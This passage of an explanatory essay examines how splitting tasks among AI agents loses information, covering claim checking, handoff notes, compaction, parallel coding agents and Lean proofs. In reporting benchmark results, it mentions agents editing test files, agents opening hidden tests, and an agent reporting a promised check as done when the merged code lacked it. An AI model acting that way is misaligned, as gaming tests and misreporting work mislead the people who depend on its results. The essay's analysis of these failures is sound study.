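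Each claim also needs suitable evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improved results only when every small claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for each small claim didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

Careful splitting may cause few problems. For *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 splits by hand and found 11 faulty, only two of them because of unresolved references. Correcting those 11 changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120. But the check looked at passages one by one, so it would miss errors that arise only between claims.

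### True claims in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test of such errors. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Every event is true, so a checker that examines each one separately would find nothing false. Adding names and dates wouldn't necessarily help, because the false suggestion comes from the order.

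The test has 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, a model listed the events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as a continuous story in the new order. The scores below give the chance that a checker rates a faithful summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50%. The first, second and fourth methods used GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
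| FActScore (single claims) | 50.5% |
| Whole summary at once | 64.2% |
| AlignScore (single sentences) | 56.6% |
| DoveScore (single claims and their order) | 65.3% |

DoveScore, the researchers' own method, checks each event separately and then counts the pairs of events that the summary puts in a different order from the source. In the story of Amy, the summary wrongly puts the outing before both the violence and the break-up, so two of the three pairs are reversed and the order score is 1/3. Multiplying by this score lowers the overall result from 100% to 33%, even though all three events are true.

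This small addition to the interface recovered everything lost by splitting, but the results were barely better than those from reading the whole summary, which were also poor. The division therefore can't explain all the difficulty. Zheng and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model might detect the reversed order when it reads the whole text.

### Deeper trees and written rebuttals

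Supporters of factored cognition can reply that Ought's trees were too small and its rules too strict. If the second expert could have written "The activists are adults, and one is a college graduate", with a supporting quotation, the judges would probably have rejected the claim about high-school students. Another level of the tree could break down the rebuttal or assemble indirect evidence from several paragraphs. Ought proposed both changes and hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually work for claims about whole collections of books.

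Ought had tried neither change when it published the results. Wei Dai, a reader, found no newer results and asked in a later comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, what had happened to the further experiments. The results at depths 1 and 2 are too close to show whether more levels help.

Deeper trees also create more chances for error. In an early experiment by EleutherAI, an open research group, GPT-3 calculated functions that depended on other functions, with a separate call for each part. This worked far better than asking for the result directly, but accuracy fell from 22.0% with one level to 5.7% with two and 0.9% with three. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic, so a current model would start with much higher accuracy, but its errors would also accumulate.

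By a rough calculation, the judges of a depth-5 tree would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Ought's depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps, one for the main claim and 3.2 for its subclaims. If every subclaim branches at the same rate, a depth-5 tree has about 152 steps. Under the rule that a claim fails if any step is weak, judges who accept each sound step 99% of the time would accept a true claim only 22% of the time. To accept it 90% of the time, they would have to be right about 99.93% of sound steps. A program that checks proofs can be that reliable, but Ought's judges often disagreed widely about a single step.

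## Dividing a long job into successive stages

An agent that works for hours usually has to take its steps in order, and an early omission can affect everything that follows. Suppose a theatre asks an agent to move its 8,214 customer records from an old booking system to a new one without emailing any customers. The agent has to export the records, tidy them, import them and test the result, which might take several hundred steps.

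There are several ways to divide such a job into stages, and each loses different information. A planner can set *subgoals*, such as "import the records without errors". A worker with a subgoal knows when its stage is finished, but not necessarily what later stages need from it. The agent can also delegate a stage to a *subagent*, a second agent that starts with written instructions and an otherwise empty context, so it lacks the conversation with the theatre. The main agent, in turn, sees only the subagent's report. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000. With *compaction*, the agent continues alone and replaces its history with a summary when its context is nearly full, losing whatever the summary leaves out.

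### Leaving by the nearest door

A worker can meet its subgoal and still harm the job. For example, the theatre's agent could import the records without errors by deleting the 60 that cause them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives an example we can work out exactly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. MAXQ divides that learning into subtasks.

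A robot in the left of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right one, and it loses one point per move. Two doors connect the rooms. The upper door is four moves from the robot and two from the goal, while the lower door is two moves from the robot and six from the goal. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the left room and going to the goal.

| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
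|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The first subtask ends when the robot reaches either door, and both count as equally good. The robot therefore learns to take the lower door, which is the quickest way out of the room but makes the whole route two moves longer.

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that keep to the given subtasks. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask's own goal, given the policies of the subtasks below it. If the subtask is to leave a room, taking the nearest door is recursively optimal, but it is not hierarchically optimal when another door gives a shorter route overall. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best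 possible policy, because the subtasks may rule out the best route.

MAXQ is designed to achieve only recursive optimality, so that the program can learn each subtask without reference to the rest of the job. A robot that has learned to leave a room can use that skill on any errand, but it will leave the same way whatever its destination.

The remedy is to value the exits correctly. If leaving by the upper door scores −2 and leaving by the lower door −6, the robot compares totals of −6 and −8 and takes the upper door. But whoever sets these values has to know the length of the route beyond each door, which dividing the task was supposed to make unnecessary. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving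 the undivided problem.

A careless definition of "finished" can lengthen the robot's route or even keep it from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room. The first subtask then sends it out again, and the cycle repeats. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make, and hard to avoid in more complex problems.

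The problem of the doors doesn't arise if a subtask can end in only one state. An agent's subgoals rarely meet this condition. For example, there are many ways to import records without errors. Precise criteria can at least rule out the worst end states. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications. Before each stage, one agent proposed what it would build and how to test it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until they agreed. In a project to build a program for making video games, one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The second agent then clicked through the running program to check that it met the criteria.

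The program built in stages produced a playable game, while in a single agent's version the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. But the staged version cost over 20 times as much and also had a more detailed plan and an independent tester, so the agreed criteria may explain only part of the difference.

### Details lost in delegation

When a subagent gets something wrong, the cause may lie before, during or after the handoff. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In this benchmark, a model has to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks customer documents against company policy. The model interviews a simulated client, explores the client's systems, and writes and tests the program. In the researchers' own setup, a coordinating agent conducts the interview and delegates the coding to a subagent, which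 sees only what the coordinator writes in each call and any files in the shared workspace.

Most lost details are hard to count, so the researchers looked at the exact names of data fields, which either appear in the program or don't. They assigned each failure to one of three causes:

- An *elicitation gap*: the coordinator never obtained the detail.
- A *hand-off loss*: the coordinator had the detail, but none of its calls to the subagent contained it.
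- An *implementation error*: the subagent received the detail and still got it wrong.

In one case, the coordinator's instructions stated that the text of an attached document arrives in a field called "file_data", but the coordinator told the subagent that the text "is whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed three other names for the field, so the finished program never read the document it was supposed to review. This attempt scored 0.37 out of 1. Another attempt by the same model, whose coordinator had mentioned decoding the "file data", scored 0.50.

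Hand-off losses affected 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), and all of them concerned attachments. That rate includes many builds in which this loss could not occur. The rate was 23% in the three tasks with attachments and 57% (24 of 42) in the policy-checking task. Among failures involving the fields that programs have to return, 19 were elicitation gaps and six were implementation errors.

In that task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, and the others scored 0.44. Part of this gap is probably due to differences between the models, because weaker ones lost the field name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of its 18 builds with attachments, while Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did.

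The rate is a lower bound for two reasons. The researchers counted an implementation error if the coordinator passed on the field name only after the subagent had written the code, even though the subagent didn't have the name when it needed it. They also searched only for exact field names, so they would have missed any case where the coordinator left out a business rule or something the client said in the interview.

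Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost the field name in four of 18 builds. But these two models and Claude Opus 5 never failed to read attachments when they worked in Claude Code or Codex, where one agent can read the specification and write the program itself. The researchers didn't test the other models there. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their subagent the specification as a file, which would prevent the losses they measured but wouldn't supply details that the coordinator never asked for. Claude Opus 5, the best model at interviewing the client, obtained 65% of the relevant requirements, compared with 83% for people. When the researchers put all the requirements in the task description, scores rose by 7 to 20 points out of 100 in four comparisons, though they didn't test whether chance could explain the gains.

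### Replacing a history with a summary

Compaction is a handoff from an agent to itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises its history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and details of the program, and discarding redundant tool output. It then continues with this summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can omit details that turn out to matter later, and advises developers to make the summary complete first and then shorten it.

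A milder method is to clear old tool results but keep the record of each call. Anthropic's documentation recommends this for results that the agent can fetch again. Rereading a file takes little work, but the file may have changed since the agent used it to make a decision.

A *context reset* goes further than compaction by handing the job to a fresh agent with only a structured note and the files. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that tended to finish work too early when it seemed to be near its context limit. Compaction didn't stop this.

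Whoever writes the summary has to predict what later steps will need. The system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the context, so the agent can reread the events before a particular moment. Like Belcak and colleagues' searchable file, the log lets the agent correct a bad summary, but the agent still has to suspect that something is missing. If the summary leaves out the theatre's instruction not to email customers, nothing may prompt the agent to look for it.

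One safeguard is to exempt the original request from compaction. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compacts its history when the context reaches 90% of its 128,000-token budget. It writes a summary of up to 8,000 characters and keeps the original request and the last three rounds of work word for word. The system compacted its history in 35 of 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a slide deck from web sources. Tasks with more compactions didn't score systematically lower, but the researchers had no runs of the same tasks without compaction, so this doesn't show that it is harmless. When they switched off the system's memory functions, the context overflowed or the agent lost track of its work.

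### A million steps without an error

A handoff can lose almost nothing if the note contains everything that matters. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme case of this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models of the time that tried to write out a whole solution failed after at most a few hundred moves.

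Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, made a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of every disc and the previous move. The model returned its move and the new position, and both went into the next prompt.

Each step also had a vote. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls happen to agree with one another, a lead of *k* votes goes to the right answer with probability

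1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, we would expect about 1,000 errors in the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. The actual run had no errors.

Voting works best with tiny pieces, because two long answers are unlikely to match in every detail. For a 1% error rate per move and a 95% target for solving the whole puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives a cost about twice as high with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times as high with 1,000.

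The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time. Discarding these answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The complete state of the puzzle fits in a line or two. How the discs reached their positions doesn't matter, so a worker needs only the positions, the previous move and the strategy. In the theatre's job, the right next step may depend on why the agent kept two similar records, what it has already tried and what the client said at the start. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter, so nobody can prove that a note is complete. Two good answers to "tidy these records" would also rarely match exactly,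 which makes voting harder.

Having the complete current state isn't enough either. The robot in the maze always has its exact location and still takes the wrong door. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this problem by putting a correct strategy in every prompt. They describe their experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, and leave open which important problems can be divided into such small steps.

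### What to put in a handoff note

When the complete state won't fit, the worker who is about to stop can still write the note in a fixed order:

1. Copy the original request word for word.
2. List the decisions made so far, with the reason for each.
3. List every open obligation, including anything temporary that someone has to undo.
4. Give exact names, numbers and dates, or the file that contains them.
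5. State what the next stage requires of the work, such as formats and field names, and attach the specification.
6. State what nobody has checked.

Here is such a note from the theatre's agent after the import.

> The request was "Move all our customer records to the new system before 12 September. Do not email any customers." The old system has 8,214 records and the new one has 8,154. The other 60 are in rejected.csv and still need importing. The new system accepts dates only in the form 2026-09-12, and the full specification is in import_spec.json. I kept 212 pairs of records that share an email address, because couples often book separately. Automatic emails are off in the new system and need to be switched back on after the final test, or nobody will receive tickets. I have not checked gift vouchers.

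A summary such as "Import finished, a few records rejected" would be true, but the next worker might merge the 212 pairs as duplicates or leave the automatic emails off, and would have no reason to look at the vouchers. The open obligations are like the holds in Anchan and Sen's ledgers, where the next agent needed the amount of each hold to release it.

OneDayAgent and Anthropic's published guidance cover much of this list, in different ways.

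| Item | OneDayAgent | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Every worker and the final checker receive it | An agent turns it into a list of features |
| Decisions and reasons | Only if the worker's summary mentions them | Compaction keeps design decisions |
| Open obligations | Only if the summary mentions them | Unresolved bugs and unfinished features |
| Exact values | In the result files | In files and the session log |
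| Interface requirements | In the subtask's description | Agreed criteria, code and tests |
| What nobody has checked | No separate entry | A mark on each feature that has passed its tests |

The list of features comes from a system that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, the first agent also creates a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository that records every change to the program. A later agent can therefore see which features still fail without relying on the previous agent's account.

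In OneDayAgent, each worker passes on a brief summary and its result files, but not its full history. At the end, a checker compares the result with the original request and sends it back for repair if something is missing. In one task, a worker collected text and pictures for a slide deck, but the worker assigned to edit the deck failed because of a file error. The checker found that the deck was missing, and the repair stage produced it.

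Zheng, Fang and colleagues tested the division and the final check separately on the 104 tasks:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

The final check seems to achieve as much as dividing the task, at much lower cost. But the version that added only the check repaired just four tasks. Those repairs would have had to raise each task's score by 0.87 on average to produce the whole gain, so some of the gain is probably chance. The same may be true of the gain from subtasks. The experiment didn't vary the contents of the notes, and Anthropic's guidance reports no such test. The measurements in *AppSci-Bench* support passing on exact interface requirements, but the case for recording reasons and unchecked work rests mainly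 on examples.

A longer handoff note isn't always better. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that removing over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions caused no measurable loss on programming tests with the company's newer models. Some of the old rules had contradicted what users asked for. The guidance now favours specifications written as code, detailed tests or marking schemes, and recommends a working mock-up of a web page over a description. This suggests that a handoff note should be short and refer to exact files.

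Better models may need fewer handoffs. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped using context resets in its system for building applications, because that model rarely stopped before the work was done. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into stages and let one agent build the whole application, using compaction when needed. It kept the planner, because without one the agent built applications with fewer features. It also kept a tester at the end, which still found faults in the parts that the model couldn't build reliably alone.

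## Dividing a project among agents working at the same time

Agents that work at the same time all start from the same copy of the project. Unlike agents that work in stages, which can read what earlier agents finished, they usually don't see each other's changes until someone combines the results.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, describe a failure that can follow. A service keeps its prices in a database. One agent adds a *cache*, a store of recent answers that saves looking them up again, and makes the existing update function delete the cached copy of any price it changes. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. With both changes in place, the program can go wrong in three steps:

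1. A customer looks up an item. The program finds a price of 100 in the database and puts a copy in the cache.
2. The shop lowers the price to 80 with the bulk update, which changes the database but not the cache.
3. Another customer looks up the item. The program finds 100 in the cache and returns it.

Each *patch*, or set of edits, works correctly alone. Without the bulk update, every price change clears the cached copy, and without the cache there is no old copy to return. The patches also merge cleanly, because Git reports a conflict only when two patches change the same or neighbouring lines. The second agent assumed that the program still kept prices only in the database. Nobody had told it that, with the cache added, every price change anywhere in the program must clear the cached copy.

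### How often patches interfere

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark, STALE, to measure such failures. They count it as *interference* when a test passes with each patch alone but fails with both. Their main experiments used Django, a large Python framework for building websites.

One experiment used 417 pairs of tasks drawn from changes that Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted. Agents wrote their own patches for both tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, which broke a single test.

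The researchers also built 36 tasks around 12 real Django functions. In each task, a prepared patch renamed a function, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that used the old version. The two changes interfered in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the model received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. In most of the other 19, the patches no longer merged cleanly.

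Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents interfere with each other in everyday work. The reviewed changes had already been through a process that makes changes compatible, and the researchers had excluded pairs whose original patches conflicted line by line. In one batch, those pairs were about 36% of the candidates. The constructed tasks forced the agent to use a function that another patch was designed to break. A realistic estimate would need patches that agents wrote in parallel, collected before anyone reviewed or repaired them.

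The reviewed pairs at first seemed to show much more interference because the researchers checked each patch alone against only its own task's tests, but checked the combination against the tests for both tasks. If patch B broke something that only task A's tests covered, B would pass its own tests and the combination would fail, which would look like interference even though B alone caused the failure. Some agents had also edited the test files. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran every test on every version.

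### Two agents and two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 652 tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same code. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the patches and run the tests for both features.

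Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The paired agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but the messages made no significant difference to success.

Merge conflicts occurred at a rate of 29.4% when an agent's first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing where to edit doesn't settle what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents divided the lines between them without any conflict but never discussed which values their code should use.

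The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had explained its plan, but the other worked as if those changes would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged program didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't have noticed because it had no access to that agent's copy. In the remaining 26%, communication itself failed, such as when a question about which approach to use went unanswered.

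In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought another feature, some decline was inevitable, because every feature has to work. For features that succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate with two implies about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so the added features alone wouldn't explain the drop.

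### What newer agents do with messages

The gap remains with newer models. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who each give an agent a request without knowing about the others. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has two kinds of task. In a *contradictory* task, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option for descending order. Each agent might rewrite the same line, although one line could do both. In a *complementary* task, the two parts need a compatible interface, so the code fails if a function returns a list and its caller expects a dictionary.

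The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the final program met both requests. The open-model figures are averages over three models, each run in two agent programs.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
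| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

We can't compare these rates directly with CooperBench's, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks that require coordination. But the failures have changed. The earlier agents often sent vague or inaccurate messages, while 88% of the conversations between Claude Opus 4.8 agents on contradictory tasks were about the code in dispute, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. Agents often read the messages too late for them to help. They checked mainly at the start and end of their work, so they read only 21% to 23% of messages before making their first edit and never read about a third.

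Agents could fail even after reaching a correct agreement. Sometimes they built the agreed design but used different variable names or imported files in a different order, which caused a merge conflict. In other cases, each agent left the merging to the other.

Giving each agent the other's full request helped far more than messages alone. The agents then chose an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations on contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Sharing the requests partly undoes the division of work, since in 15% of conversations one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew. This approach also used 2.74 times as many price-weighted tokens as a single agent on the contradictory tasks.

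Having the agents work in turn recovered most of the loss for only 18% more tokens than a single agent. But in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote the first one's work. Across the two kinds of task, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handoffs when the second agent could see the history of edits. The second agent often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at its own request and replaced them. A handoff note that gives the reason for each change might prevent this, but the study didn't test one.

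### Scheduling the work in advance

If agents often read messages too late, a planner can try to settle overlaps before they start. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats the problem as one of scheduling. For each piece, someone lists the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. The planner then does three things:

1. It lets pieces run at the same time only if they change different files.
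2. It merges a piece that changes an interface before the pieces that use it.
3. It tells each agent which files to leave alone, or what a changed interface will look like.

This planner takes the pieces as given and schedules when each can run, whereas Co-Coder groups closely linked files to reduce the overhead of boundaries.

One test in Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, resembles the hotel booking site that switched from euros to cents. One agent replaces an invoice's *amount* field, in dollars, with *amountCents*, in whole cents. In a separate file, another agent writes code that uses the invoice. The patches merge cleanly, but the second agent's code is wrong if it uses the old field.

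| Model | No coordination | Warning that a teammate may be editing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The warning was deliberately vague, while the planner gave the agent the exact new field before it started work, so the test can't separate the benefit of early information from the benefit of detail. STALE's messages also described the exact change, which suggests that detail accounts for much of the benefit. Timing also matters, since warnings in Muku's simulations worked when one piece started after another but had no effect when several agents were already editing the same file.

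Agents working on different files avoid merge conflicts almost by definition. Muku acknowledges this and says the open question is whether agents respect their limits. In five runs with Opus 4.8, no agent changed a forbidden file, but five runs are too few to rule out fairly frequent violations. Muku also listed the files and interfaces by hand. In a real project, the planner may not know that adding a cache will affect every function that changes a price.

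A stricter system makes agents declare their edits and blocks any that overlap. Nikolaev tested this in *Claim Plane* (2026) on six pairs of CooperBench features. Without the system, two pairs passed when agents worked in parallel. All six passed with the strictest version, but only because it made every pair work one after the other. Three passed with a version that let half the pairs start in parallel, and four passed when every pair ran in sequence without the system. With six pairs and one run each, these differences could easily be chance, and Nikolaev presents them only as a check that the mechanism works.

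### A rounding rule between two agents

Scheduling can keep edits apart, but someone still has to decide what happens at each interface. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) ran teams of up to 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. In one task, the team had to program an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten.

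Every failure concerned whether to round amounts at each step or only once at the end. If three items each carry 1.004 euros of tax, rounding first gives a total of 3.00 euros and rounding last gives 3.01. The instructions included a rule for this, split between two steps. The agent that calculated the tax had to pass it on unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoice had to round every figure. One agent had both instructions in the smaller teams, but in the teams of eight they were divided between two agents. All ten teams discussed rounding and exchanged more messages than the teams of four, but none resolved the issue.

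The number of agents alone doesn't explain the failure. Teams of 16 agents, again with one step per agent, succeeded in all 20 runs of a longer, 16-step task. The study's success rates may be too high, because agents opened the hidden tests in 234 of the 1,902 main runs, but that would hardly explain why the teams of eight failed.

Telling one agent that it was the coordinator didn't reliably help. In another task, some agents held contradictory rules. When that task was repeated with placeholders in place of the hidden tests, teams of eight that could use shared files freely succeeded in 26 of 31 runs without a coordinator and 23 of 31 with one. Destefanis and Aste argue that every interface needs an owner. For the invoice, the simplest solution would be to give both halves of the rounding rule to one agent, as the smaller teams did.

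How agents share information also affects how many tokens they produce. In a task where each agent had part of one specification, requiring teams of eight to coordinate through shared files reduced their output tokens by about 42%. Every agent can read a shared file, whereas a message reaches only one. In a four-step task where agents already passed their work through files, the same requirement increased output tokens by 10%.

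### Parallel reading and parallel writing

These results bear on a 2025 dispute between Anthropic and Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a conversation with Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan, gives as the main objection that information gets lost when several agents share a programming task. My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* retells Cognition's example of a clone of Flappy Bird, a simple video game, in which one agent draws a Super Mario-style background and another makes a bird that doesn't match it.

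Cognition's argument applies even when instructions are good, because an agent makes many small decisions that no instruction mentions, and other agents' work has to fit them. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the argument, therefore says agents should share the full record of their work, not only messages. But two agents that start at the same moment have no record to share yet, so the agent that added the bulk update could have read everything about the project and still not known about the cache.

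Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* describes a lead agent that sends subagents to explore different aspects of a question at the same time. This suits questions that lead in several independent directions, such as who the directors of a hundred companies are, and it lets the agents together read far more than would fit in one context window.

ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude* reports that the multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research tests, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens. When Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal reasoning budgets, the single agents generally did at least as well.

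The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* summarises a comparison by the software company LangChain, which found that reading is easier to divide than writing. Two agents can research different companies without affecting each other, and if their findings disagree, the lead agent can check the sources. But if two agents make different assumptions while writing code, they may produce a program that doesn't work, with no sign of where the assumptions differ.

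Cognition has since adopted a version of this division. According to gu-log's *context-engineering*, Yan recommends in a follow-up ten months later that only one agent at a time change the program while others advise. For example, a reviewing agent with a fresh context finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe.

Some reading tasks are hard to divide among agents, especially when each question depends on the answer to the last. Agents can write different pieces at the same time when an exact interface specifies in advance what each piece may assume about the others.

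### Proofs with interfaces that a computer checks

A formal proof in Lean has such interfaces, because the statement of each lemma specifies what it assumes and establishes. Suppose one agent has to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and another uses this to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The second agent needs only the statement, so it can start before the first has finished. The way the first agent writes its proof cannot break the second's work, whereas the cache changed what other code had to do.

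Lean also detects some bad boundaries. If the planner leaves out "above 1", the lemma is false because 1 has no prime factor, so the first agent can't complete a proof that Lean accepts. If the lemma covers only even numbers, the first agent can prove it, but Lean rejects the second agent's attempt to apply it to an odd number.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far this kind of division can go. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the 11-day project proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, averaging about 440 lines of Lean each. That team used a system called Prove2Me, while the later team of 1,000 agents that Martin describes used general tools and a shared database. The later team's success suggests that specialised software isn't essential, although the newer model may have made up for some of the difference. Exact statements alone weren't enough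 even here, since the early attempts failed when agents lost track of which statements still needed proofs.

An even larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, show the initial blueprint they gave the agents, with statements drawn from 139 papers and books. A Chinese press report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

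The original proof was also divided, among about 100 mathematicians who wrote more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. The interfaces between the articles were theorems in ordinary mathematical prose, and no computer checked them. Axiom found many small errors, including theorems that lacked a necessary condition. Such an omission is risky at a boundary because a later author may apply the theorem to a case its proof doesn't cover. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

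The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a central step in the classification. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof by the mathematician Walter was false, and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The theorem is still true, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. But no agent could have completed the published argument, however good its instructions, because the argument relied on a false claim. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Lyons and Solomon, to prove a new theorem and reach the result in a different way.

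Agents can also choose definitions that don match or are wrong. If one agent's lemmas count from 0 and another's from 1, the agents can't combine them in Lean until someone proves that the difference doesn't matter. This takes time but can't make the final proof wrong. A mistaken definition in the final theorem is more serious, because Lean checks whether a proof establishes its statement, not whether the statement is the one people intended. Suppose an agent defined "simple group" to include only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The classification would then be a short exercise, and Lean would accept the proof even though it covered only those groups.

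People therefore have to read the final statement and every definition it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the definitions cover little more than whole numbers, addition and powers. For the classification, they include those of 16 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, some of which are hard to define.

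## Finding out whether the boundary caused the error

When a Lean proof fails, the checker shows which file contains the error. In most other work, someone notices an error in the finished result and has to work out where it came from. Suppose three workers each summarise 30 pages of a 90-page report on a flood inquiry. Page 29 mentions that engineers had switched off the river alarm for repairs. Page 32 begins, "For this reason, nobody warned the residents." The final summary says the inquiry found no explanation for the missing warning.

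This error has at least three possible causes. The second worker may have overlooked a fuller explanation in its own piece, on page 47. The aggregator may have received both facts and failed to connect them. Or the first worker may have left out what looked like a routine repair, so that no later step had both facts.

The remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model or shorter pieces might help if a worker was careless, but shorter pieces create more boundaries, which would make the problem worse if the division caused the error. It makes sense to read the workers' notes first. If both facts are there, the aggregator caused the error. If one is missing, the notes alone don't show why, and the tests below can help.

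### Moving the boundary

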